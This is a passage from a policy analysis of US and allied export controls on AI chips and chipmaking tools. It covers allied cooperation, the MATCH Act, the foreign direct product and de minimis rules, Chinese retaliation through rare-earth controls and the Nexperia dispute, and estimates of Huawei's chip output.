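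A partner government that says its law forbids a control may still be able to impose it. Allied officials told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing powers to impose restrictions they had previously thought would need new legislation. An assessor should ask which provision the government has considered and whether it has ever read that provision more broadly.

### What firms would gain if their country refused

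ASML had sales of 32.7 billion euros in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that a US proposal to restrict ASML's older machines would threaten 5 to 7 billion euros of sales in China, or 15 to 21 percent of the company's 2025 total. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a figure of up to $9 billion for the sales at risk.

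These figures overstate what ASML would eventually lose. Morningstar added that demand for ASML's machines is strong enough that it could sell most of them elsewhere. If ASML redirected three quarters of the threatened sales, its net loss would be 1.25 to 1.75 billion euros. Assessors need to estimate this net loss, which will be much larger in a slump, when no other customers are waiting. A government that accepts a control during a boom may therefore come under pressure to loosen it later.

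Japan has more to lose, since about half of its chipmaking equipment sales went to China in the first three quarters of 2024. South Korea is exposed through its companies' factories in China as well as its exports. Samsung and SK Hynix have invested more than $20 billion in plants in Xi'an and Dalian.

China can also punish a government for joining. Its ambassador to the Netherlands warned in an interview that "China won't just swallow this". In December 2024, within days of a new US control, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States and opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have reason to expect similar retaliation, and an estimate based only on lost sales would omit this risk.

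Supplier countries are also more tempted to refuse to join as others sign on. Countries that are still selling split the diverted orders, but the last country selling can get all of those orders and charge more.

### The gap between the US and allied tool controls

The chipmaking controls of 2022 and 2023 show how much the fourth question matters. The United States acted first, without its partners:

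| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States controls advanced chipmaking tools for China |
| Early 2023 | The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reach a deal |
| March 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands announce their controls |
| July 2023 | Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment take effect |
| September 2023 | The Dutch controls take effect |

So Chinese firms had about nine months to buy from Japan and eleven to buy from the Netherlands, and for the last few of those months they knew roughly when the sales would stop. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up 72 percent from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a *Financial Times* analysis of the customs data.

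Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, because China was building factories for older kinds of chips and the customs totals include equipment that no country had controlled. But stockpiling is the most likely explanation for much of it, given the timing and the origin of the machines.

An assessor could have foreseen most of this in October 2022. Chinese firms and officials had started stockpiling chips and tools after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. The Netherlands and Japan were known to make many of the machines, and neither had announced a matching control. China normally imported about $1.45 billion of equipment a month, so it would import about $16 billion during an eleven-month wait even if buyers didn't rush. At the pace of summer 2023, it would import $27.5 billion. Both numbers are upper limits because they count every type of tool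 from every country. Even a fraction of either amount would have justified delaying the US announcement until the partners were ready.

The Dutch case also gives some indication of how long persuasion takes. The first Trump administration reportedly got the Netherlands to limit EUV exports in 2019 by showing its leaders classified intelligence. In October 2020, an internal Dutch defence ministry memo warned that continued exports of advanced chip technology could one day expose a NATO member to more advanced weapons. Dutch officials therefore had their own security reasons to act, but getting even a narrow control had taken high-level pressure and classified intelligence.

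Later rounds went faster. After the US controls of December 2024, the Dutch government announced further tool controls on 15 January 2025, due to take effect on 1 April, four months after the American ones. Japan announced plans to control another 21 items the same month. Once a country has a national list for chipmaking tools, officials only have to add entries to it. A year is a sensible starting estimate for a country's first control outside the international regimes, though four to six months may be enough for an extension.

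Machines bought before a partner country adopts controls keep producing chips for years, but they need maintenance. The *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) from the Vandenberg Coalition, which favours tighter controls, says that China has imported hundreds of Dutch immersion DUV machines and that they need constant servicing from ASML. A partner that acts late can therefore make up for some of the delay by restricting servicing and spare parts.

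### Staff, penalties and results

An assessor shouldn't assume that an export control agency smaller than BIS will catch many violations, because even BIS, the best-funded, was struggling to keep up. Its budget was $222.4 million in the 2024 fiscal year, which according to CSIS was almost twice what Germany planned to give its export control office for 2025. But BIS's licensing workload had roughly doubled since 2012 while its budget for that work stayed about flat after inflation, and its staff relied on computer systems from 2006 and 2008.

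Penalties are easier to judge than staffing, because the assessor can compare them with the value of the forbidden sale. In November 2024 BIS fined the US chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for shipping wafers to a company on the Entity List. The fine was about 3 percent of the shipment's value, so a firm with a 10 percent profit margin would still have made money after paying it. To make the same comparison for a partner's law, the assessor needs the maximum penalty, the penalties that courts or agencies have imposed, and a rough estimate of how often violators get caught.

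Taiwan's record is mixed. TSMC, its largest chipmaker, stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 to comply with US rules. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made components in a Huawei AI chip, and reporters traced some of TSMC's production to a Chinese design company, Sophgo, that was passing chips to Huawei. In June 2025 Taiwan's trade administration put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted companies, so Taiwanese firms now need their own government's permission to supply them. The United States had listed Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020.

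Countries that resell or host chips also matter, even if they make none. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the machines. Singapore's government has said that it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, so prosecutors relied on the alleged lie to the seller and might not have been able to charge a buyer who had not lied.

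Malaysia went further in July 2025, when its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. Traders must give at least 30 days' notice. The rule gives Malaysian customs officers a local offence to investigate, but it applies only when chips leave or pass through the country, so it does not stop a Chinese firm from renting chips in a Malaysian data centre.

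Governments seem to enforce controls most readily when the technology gives their own industry an advantage. South Korea has repeatedly used an industrial technology law, which requires no link to weapons, to stop its firms from transferring know-how to China. Taiwan reviews people who work in its most sensitive technologies before they travel to China. A partner's trade-secret and investment laws may therefore be a better guide to its behavior than its export control law.

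### Treaty lists, informal deals and the 2024 framework

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement across the world write its control lists into national law, so listing an item leaves a buyer fewer countries to turn to. But every member must agree to a new entry, and Russia is a member, so an assessor should give a proposed AI control almost no chance of being listed while Russia can block it. Members can usually add items only once a year, and CSIS estimates that an addition can take up to three years even when things go well. The founding document also says that the arrangement will not be "directed against any state or group of states".

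Informal understandings are quicker to reach. The 2023 deal among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands took a few months to negotiate, and each government could describe its controls as a national decision. Japan's trade minister said the government had no particular country in mind, and his Dutch counterpart called Dutch policy "country-neutral". Describing them this way probably made the controls easier to defend at home and to China.

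To get its partners to join, the United States accepted weaker rules than its own. Kevin Wolf, a former senior US export control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that the partners would not restrict their citizens' support for advanced chipmaking, list Chinese companies as BIS does, or control items for China's own toolmakers. Japan's licensing policy was also looser. American exporters generally faced a presumption of denial, but Reuters reported that Japan would not apply one.

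In September 2024 the United States tried a more organised approach, a plurilateral control, which a group of suppliers adopts together outside the consensus regimes. BIS began requiring licences to export certain quantum, chipmaking and metal 3D-printing items to nearly every destination. It then created a licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, that let countries that had adopted equivalent controls on the same items buy them from the United States without applying for a licence each time.

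Several countries adopted controls on similar technologies around then. Germany added wafer-inspection and etching equipment in July. Japan added certain electron microscopes and the technology for a new transistor design in September, and the Netherlands added quantum, semiconductor and 3D-printing items in October. The licence exception's contribution is hard to judge because some of these governments acted before BIS published it. More likely, officials had agreed on the items beforehand and the exception rewarded governments for following through.

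The reward matters little to a country that buys few of these goods from the United States. It also depends on having an equivalent rule, which does not show how many licences the country refuses, and the framework did not cover AI chips. Still, a partner's place on the published list of eligible countries is much better evidence than a minister's promise, because anyone can look up which items the partner has controlled.

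### How partners received the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, would have had almost unrestricted access to AI chips. China and other arms-embargoed countries stayed under a near-ban. Most of the rest, more than a hundred countries, would have faced caps on how many chips they could buy.

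The rule put ten EU members in the favoured group and left out the other 17, including Poland, although the EU is a single market. Two vice-presidents of the European Commission objected at once. They said the EU represented "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk" and should be able to buy advanced chips without limits.

The United States needs the European Commission and member states to keep tools and components from China, but with the AI Diffusion Rule it told most member states that it did not trust them with chips. When BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, it cited damage to relations with dozens of countries as one of its reasons. The rule's country tiers might have reduced smuggling through third countries, but an assessor would have had to weigh that against the loss of goodwill in the negotiations over tools.

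### Setting allies a deadline

Congress is now considering a more forceful approach, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would give allies a fixed time to match US controls on chipmaking tools. Its sponsors complain that US restrictions are stronger than those of close allies, and the Republican sponsor says the present situation "puts American companies last" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

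The version put before a House committee in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), works as follows:

- Within 90 days, US agencies identify the essential tools that no country of concern makes in high volume at comparable quality, and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.
- They start talks with supplier countries at once and report to Congress on the results within 120 days.
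- After 240 days, they certify that every allied supplier has adopted controls with "the same practical effect" as the American ones, or name those that have not.
- For any country they name, the Commerce Department must extend US controls to its tools, including servicing at the listed factories.
- The department can postpone the 240-day deadline once, by up to 60 days, if allies are taking concrete steps.

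If an ally complies, the agencies may lift the US controls on its exports, but they must restore them if the ally later weakens its own rules, including through how it grants licences. This test is better than the one in the 2024 framework because it covers how the ally handles licence applications as well as the text of its law.

The deadline is less impressive because, with the extension, it gives allies 300 days, close to the eleven months between the American and Dutch controls in 2022 and 2023. Other accounts of the bill, including Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, give 150 days. Either way, Chinese buyers have known about the proposal since April 2026. Before any extension, the House text requires a report on steps to prevent stockpiling. An assessor should count the months of debate as part of the gap, since customers can order machines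 as soon as they believe a ban is coming.

On 9 December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. A day earlier, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) had cited Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, who thought the export-control bill was too broad and might have to wait until the following year.

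Allies have objected to the bill. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely ill-advised", and his trade minister travelled to Washington that week to lobby against it. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. The objection is partly about who decides. The Dutch government already restricts exports of ASML's most advanced machines and could in principle restrict older ones too, but it insists on making that choice itself.

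The bill would also make US policy harder to reverse by writing the tool controls into law, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out. This could help persuade other governments to join. A government that gives up billions in sales wants to know that the United States won't relax its own rules a year later, and the decision to allow H200 sales to China is unlikely to have reassured the Dutch government. But a statute is also slow to correct if Congress picks the wrong machines.

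### Can an agreement last?

There is a good case for Cremean's view that groups of suppliers can generally reach agreement. The most important machines come from a handful of allied countries, several of which have imposed controls that cost their own firms money. ASML's order book shows that the loss can be bearable. Some officials in these countries have also come to see the danger themselves. Reinette Klever, then the Dutch trade minister, said of the September 2024 controls on DUV machines, "I've made this decision for reasons of security."

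Sceptics argue that a group of suppliers behaves like a cartel, in which each member does best by selling while the others hold back. For example, Japan belonged to COCOM, the Cold War export control group, yet in 1987 US intelligence discovered that a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, had supplied the Soviet Union with milling machines for submarine propellers. Japan strengthened its law under American pressure, but only after the Soviet navy had the machines.

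Both accounts fit the record, but for different machines. The Dutch restrictions on EUV have lasted since 2019. They involve only one supplier and one government, and EUV has an obvious link to the most advanced chips. Partners have been slower to agree on older tools and have agreed to less, because these tools have more makers, bring in more Chinese revenue and also produce ordinary chips for cars and appliances. A regulator can reasonably count on partners for a short list of the most advanced equipment. For a broad list, it would be safer to assume that at least one important supplier country will join late or leave out servicing, and check whether the control would still be worth having.

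### Signs that promised cooperation is weak

Some warnings are visible before a control takes effect, and others appear in the first year:

- The partner has announced an intention but has not named the legal provision, the items or the starting date. Each missing detail usually means more months of sales.
- Its ministers present the control as a favour to the United States. Wolf found that allied governments often did "not really understand" why Washington wanted the China controls. A government that sees no danger to itself has little reason to refuse a profitable licence.
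- The rule requires a licence but sets no policy of refusal, and the government won't publish how many applications it approves.
- The rule covers new machines but not spare parts, software updates or visits by engineers.
- Companies don't lower their forecasts of sales to China after the announcement. They have usually read the draft more closely than anyone else, and they can be liable to investors if they mislead them.
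- Exports of the controlled items to China stay level after the starting date, or fall while exports to a neighbouring country rise by a similar amount. Customs categories are often too broad to separate controlled machines from uncontrolled ones, so the assessor may need company accounts as well.
- A year passes without an inspection, a refused licence or a penalty. Perfect compliance would look the same from outside, but in a trade worth billions of dollars it is the less likely explanation.

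## Extending controls to goods made abroad

If a supplier country refuses to join a control, the United States can claim authority over that country's goods under two rules. The de minimis rule covers foreign products based on the American parts they contain. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covers foreign products made with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. Under either rule, a Dutch company may need a licence from Washington to ship a Dutch machine to China.

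Foreign companies mostly comply with these rules because they need American parts, software and customers more than they need any one Chinese order. The rules work less well if a company could do without US technology or can't tell who its real customer is, and they can fail if the company's own government tells it not to comply. They also give China a reason to retaliate.

### The de minimis rule

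According to CustomsMobile, which reproduces the US regulations, the de minimis rule covers a foreign-made product only if controlled US content makes up more than a set percentage of its value. The limit is usually 25 percent, but it is 10 percent for a few sanctioned countries such as North Korea.

BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* explain that an American part generally counts as controlled content only if it would need a licence to go to the product's final destination. The same machine can therefore have a much higher percentage of controlled content if it goes to China than if it goes to Japan.

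Suppose a foreign toolmaker sells a $50 million machine containing $13 million of American parts that need a licence for export to China. The US share is 26 percent, so the control covers the machine. If the toolmaker replaces $500,000 of those parts with Japanese ones and keeps the price the same, the share falls to 25 percent and the control no longer applies. An assessor should be wary of any control that depends on a percentage this close to the limit.

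BIS can prevent this by setting the limit at zero, so that any controlled American part is enough to bring a foreign product under US controls. BIS has done so for some encryption technology and, since October 2023, for certain lithography machines. The November 2026 rule on rented computing has no minimum either. As Morrison Foerster explains, it applies to US-origin AI chips even when they are part of a foreign product.

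### The foreign direct product rule

Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024) describes two ways a foreign product can meet the FDPR's production test. The product can be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or it can come from a plant that is itself, or has a major component that is, the direct product of certain US technology. An American machine that a factory needs to make or test its chips can therefore bring those chips under US law.

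That would cover a huge range of goods, so each version of the FDPR adds limits on the product, the destination or the buyer. Cremean counts eight versions. The one for spacecraft, for instance, applies only to listed items going to arms-embargoed or otherwise sanctioned countries, according to BIS's text of the rule. Even when a product meets all the conditions, the exporter may not need a licence, because the FDPR gives BIS jurisdiction and other parts of the regulations determine which sales need one.

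The table applies the questions to two products. The first is an imaginary AI chip that a Shanghai company designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan. The second is a real machine, ASML's NXT:1980Di, the company's least advanced immersion lithography scanner.

| Question | Taiwanese-made AI chip, December 2026 | ASML machine, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the product? | Its TPP is 6,000, so it falls under entry 3A090.a | It aligns layers to within about 1.6 nanometres, which puts it in a range that BIS added in October 2023 |
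| How did the maker produce it? | TSMC used American machines, so the FDPR's production test is met | American parts make up less than 25 percent of its value, but the limit for this range is zero |
| Where is it going? | China | China |
| Who will use it? | A company with its headquarters in China, so delivery to its office elsewhere would also need a licence | A factory that makes advanced chips; the zero limit would not apply to a factory making only older ones |
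| Does an exemption apply? | No | No, because the Netherlands did not yet control this model |
| Who needs a US licence? | TSMC | ASML |

Small changes to the facts can reverse these results. If the chip had a TPP of 1,000, the rule for AI chips would not cover it. But if Huawei were buying that chip, the separate Huawei rule would cover it, because that rule has no performance threshold.

In September 2024, the Dutch government began requiring licences to export ASML's NXT:1980Di. The US rule's zero limit no longer applies once the exporting country controls the machine itself, so ASML then applied for licences to Dutch officials, who can inspect and prosecute the company. The US rule had served as a stopgap for less than a year before an ally's licensing requirement replaced it.

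The United States used the FDPR to stop TSMC and other chip manufacturers from supplying Huawei, according to the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips (2023). ASML's machines remained outside US reach because their American content was below 25 percent, until BIS changed the limit in October 2023. Cremean seems to have mixed up these two events when she writes that the United States used the FDPR to stop ASML from selling equipment to Huawei.

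### What the rule has achieved

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. That restricted sales from the United States, but TSMC could keep making Huawei's chips in Taiwan. In May 2020 BIS extended the FDPR to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's own designs with American software or equipment. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies, so in August BIS extended the rule again to cover those. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September.

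The effect on Huawei was large. Its revenue fell by 28.6 percent in 2021, to about 637 billion yuan, though part of that fall came from selling its Honor phone business and from other countries' restrictions on its network equipment. The last phone processor that TSMC made for Huawei, in 2020, used a 5-nanometre process. Almost three years later, in August 2023, Huawei launched a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor, but it used an older 7-nanometre process. The cutoff also gave Huawei a strong reason to help Chinese suppliers improve.

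In October 2022 BIS applied the same approach to AI. BakerHostetler's *Expanded Export Controls on Doing Business with China* (2022) lists new and expanded versions of the FDPR for advanced chips and supercomputers among that month's controls. BIS also extended the version for listed companies to Chinese organisations that it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

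The FDPR matters even for American brands. TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, and many of them go into servers elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States. Without the FDPR, BIS would have a much weaker claim to control those sales. Both companies evidently took the rule seriously. Nvidia designed slower chips for China, and Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that TSMC had suspended production of advanced chips for Biren, a Chinese designer. The rule worked less well when the real buyer was hidden, as TSMC found two years later when Sophgo passed chips made by TSMC to Huawei.

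BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two more versions of the rule that December, one for chipmaking tools and one for supplies to certain listed Chinese companies. They reach very far because they can cover a foreign tool that merely contains a chip made with American equipment, as almost every modern machine does.

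BIS added exemptions to this. The new versions do not require a US licence for tools exported from listed countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which already had their own controls. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not on the list. An etching machine shipped from Japan would need only a Japanese licence, while a similar one shipped from South Korea might need an American one.

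The December 2024 controls probably had their clearest effect on high-bandwidth memory. Samsung and SK Hynix make it in South Korea, which had no matching control, but the FDPR covers it because they use American equipment. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax the memory controls as part of a trade deal, which suggests that the controls were hurting China. The effect on chipmaking tools is harder to see. The biggest foreign suppliers were exempt, so the rule mainly closed gaps elsewhere, including at factories that US toolmakers run in Singapore and Malaysia. The prospect of an exemption also did not quickly persuade South Korea to adopt matching controls.

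In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule extended the version for AI chips to every destination in the world. BIS rescinded most of that rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach. A German company can usually still buy Taiwanese-made AI chips without a US licence. But the chips stay under US jurisdiction in Germany, so BIS can require a licence if the company later sends them to a Chinese buyer or uses them to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese customer.

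### Can a foreign maker remove the American technology?

Critics argue that the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) gives foreign companies that want to keep selling to China a reason to replace their American suppliers. If they do, US firms lose business and the rule covers fewer goods.

This happened to some extent with satellites. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under its strict weapons export rules. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space then marketed satellites as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. But removing the parts proved difficult. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges over unlicensed exports, some of which involved parts for those satellites.

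There is good evidence that Chinese companies are doing the same. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in early 2023 that the company had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned more than 4,000 circuit boards in three years. But Huawei had already lost access to many American parts, so it would have had to replace them even without the FDPR's restrictions on foreign goods.

The critics' argument is mainly about companies outside China, where the evidence for it is much weaker. No manufacturer of leading AI chips has built a production line without American equipment. ASML develops and makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so it could not easily remove American technology from the machines. *Nikkei Asia* reported in August 2025 that TSMC was removing Chinese tools, rather than American ones, from its newest production lines because it feared US restrictions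 on companies that used them.

The de minimis rule also gives companies more incentive to replace American parts, because they only have to replace enough to get below the limit. A chip manufacturer trying to escape the FDPR would have to replace every relevant American machine and design program, then show that its chips still work and that it can make enough of them. Few would do that just for Chinese sales, especially if most of their customers are American.

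The reach of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) could shrink slowly. A company won't scrap a working production line, but it may choose a Japanese machine over an American one when it builds the next. Toolmakers don't usually publish the American share of their products, so outsiders may not notice the change for years. An assessor can ask toolmakers' purchasing managers whether Chinese customers have begun to request machines without American parts, and whether each of those parts has a suitable replacement. If so, the assessor should treat the rule's reach over that product as temporary.

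### Can the foreign firm know its buyer?

TSMC can measure a chip's size and count its transistors, but it is much less able to tell who is paying the company that ordered the chip, as the Sophgo case showed.

In January 2025 BIS responded by requiring chip manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres unless the designer has been approved or authorised, or the manufacturer or packager can show otherwise. One way to show this was for a trusted packager to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion). This approach is sensible because it relies on something a factory can check. In November 2026 BIS reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, and took account of where the designer's parent company is based.

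The regulations also include a model certificate that suppliers can use to warn customers that an item may fall under the FDPR. The signer attests only to what the supplier knows. The certificate can help honest buyers follow the rules, but it does little to prevent deliberate evasion.

Some versions of the FDPR depend on the exporter's "knowledge". According to BIS's summary of the rules, the version for listed advanced-computing companies applies when an exporter knows that a product is destined for one of them. Under US law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a company can't avoid the rule just by not asking. But if a buyer hides its owner well enough, the seller may have no warning signs to follow up.

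An assessor should look at how many firms the rule relies on and how many customers each has. A few large chip manufacturers can afford staff to investigate designers. A rule that depends on thousands of small distributors that can't afford such staff will probably miss many of the sales it forbids.

### Will the foreign government cooperate?

A foreign government can help enforce the US rule, let its companies decide whether to comply, or order them not to. BIS needs at least some local help because it cannot search a warehouse abroad or seize a company's records there without the host government's consent.

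In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts. The administration penalised several of them, then dropped the restrictions after less than five months. The European governments wanted the gas and had not agreed that the pipeline was a threat, so the United States gained little from claiming legal authority over equipment made in Europe.

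No country that supplies advanced chips or chipmaking tools has ordered its companies to ignore the US AI controls. The EU has a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but it has not extended that law to chip controls. Most supplier governments accept the US rules without much enthusiasm. The US has also tended to exempt the allies whose cooperation it needs most, as it did in December 2024.

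In November 2026 BIS took a harder line, saying it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of its new rule and might restrict imports from them, require more licences for chips or downgrade their status in the US export control system. This threat may persuade a country that mostly buys or hosts chips, such as Malaysia, but it is riskier against a country that makes tools the United States needs. An assessor should ask what the foreign government would lose by ignoring Washington, and whether it has already raised the same security concern itself.

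### What can the target withhold in return?

China condemned the November 2026 rule as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). China had shown a year earlier that it could make the United States suspend a control.

That control was the affiliates rule of 30 September 2025, which covered companies at least half owned by listed ones. It applied to European subsidiaries of listed Chinese firms, so it had a similar effect abroad to the FDPR, although it wasn't a version of it. One such subsidiary was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and appliances. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, had been on the list since December 2024.

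On the same day, the Dutch economy ministry issued an order restricting Wingtech's control of Nexperia. An Amsterdam court also intervened. Court papers later showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure and said it was worried about losing chip production and know-how.

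On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged most of the company's chips. Carmakers in several countries warned of shortages, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. The chips were not advanced, but the carmakers had approved them for particular parts and could not quickly switch to other chips.

On 9 October, China announced its broadest rare-earth controls so far. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, lasers and many industrial machines, and China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that for the first time the controls covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much like the American rules on chips. The Chinese threshold was 0.1 percent of a product's value, while the usual American threshold is 25 percent. A $50 million machine would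 have needed a Chinese licence if it contained $50,000 of the controlled materials. China also planned case-by-case review for rare earths used in making advanced chips, so the controls could have hit the same foreign companies that the US controls depend on.

The timing suggests that China was responding at least partly to the affiliates rule. But it had probably prepared such detailed measures earlier, and it had already imposed rare-earth licensing in April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs. An assessor therefore can't attribute all the harm from the rare-earth controls to the affiliates rule. The rule made retaliation more likely and gave China a concession to demand in return for ending it.

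Presidents Trump and Xi reached a truce at the end of October 2025, and each side suspended its new measures for a year. When the year ended, they extended the suspensions for only two months.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth controls | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's export ban on 16 listed US organisations | Suspended for two months from 10 November 2026 |
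| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths | In force |

China extended its suspension of the rare-earth controls as part of wider trade negotiations, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Exporters must still apply for a licence to supply the 16 U.S. entities, Xinhua reports in *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (王, 2026) gives the later date for gallium and the other metals. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

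BIS has only suspended the affiliates rule, so the rule will return automatically if nobody extends the suspension again. By then, Chinese companies will have had more than a year to prepare. A listed company that owns 60 percent of a subsidiary could cut its stake to 49 percent by selling shares to an unlisted investor. The subsidiary would then fall outside the rule unless other listed companies own enough of the rest.

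The truce did not settle the Nexperia dispute. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, but the court's restrictions remain. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) that Nexperia's Dutch operation has stopped sending wafers to its Chinese plants and that Wingtech lost 406 million yuan in the first half of 2026. A Chinese court has frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and another Dutch company, according to the newspaper's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026).

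In November 2026 Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the allegations. The Amsterdam court then imposed further restrictions, with penalties of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech says these have no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

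If Nexperia's allegation is true, an attempt to keep a European chipmaker out of Chinese hands has helped create a second chipmaker in China. The dispute involves ordinary chips, so it is weak evidence of how quickly China could replace advanced ones. But it shows that an assessor estimating retaliation has to look well beyond the controlled product. A useful assessment would list everything the United States and its partners buy from the target, how many months of stock their factories hold, and how long they would need to find another supplier. If the stock would run out before they found one, the government may have to withdraw the control before it achieves anything.

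## Estimating what the target can make or buy elsewhere

A control can fail even if every supplier country supports it, because the target can make its own version of the controlled product, use stock it bought earlier or find a seller the negotiators overlooked. Each of these adds to C1, the computing power the target has despite the control.

In China's case, much depends on Huawei, whose Ascend chips account for more than three quarters of the computing power of the Chinese-designed AI chips counted in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Huawei can get the processors for more Ascends than it sells, but not enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them.

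### Finding the scarcest input

An AI chip needs processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and usually several stacks of HBM. A company can't finish more chips than its scarcest part allows:

chips = the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (good stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 2026 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. They thought China could produce enough dies for more than 5 million of Huawei's 910C chips. But they expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so CXMT's output would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. On these figures, more machines for making processors would have added nothing to Huawei's output, while another million stacks would have added 125,000 chips.

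HBM is hard to make because each layer adds a small chance that the whole stack fails. If each layer of memory attaches correctly 98 percent of the time, 85 percent of eight-layer stacks will work, but only 78 percent of twelve-layer ones.

Lithography limits how good each chip can be. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors, has no EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older machines. This is slow and causes more defects. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade.

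The scarcest input can change while a control is in force. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. By then the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more, so a control on memory may become somewhat less effective and a control on lithography more effective.

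### From wafers to computing power

Processor output is the number of wafers, multiplied by the good dies on each wafer and the performance of the finished chip. Large dies are wasteful when a factory has many defects, because one flaw can ruin the whole die. The usual approximation is:

share of dies that work = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Epoch AI gives an example in which SMIC makes a phone chip of 137 square millimetres and 70 percent of the dies work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies this rate to Huawei's 2025 flagship, the 910C, and its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950. An "H100-equivalent" is the peak computing power of one Nvidia H100, or a TPP of about 15,800.

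| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | about 665 mm² | about 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | about 6 | about 13 |

The 950 is the weaker chip by this measure, yet Huawei gets more than twice as much computing power from each wafer of 950s. Comparing only the two chips' speeds would have wrongly suggested that Huawei was going backwards. The defect rate is a guess, and chipmakers can often sell a flawed die with the bad section switched off, so real output may be higher.

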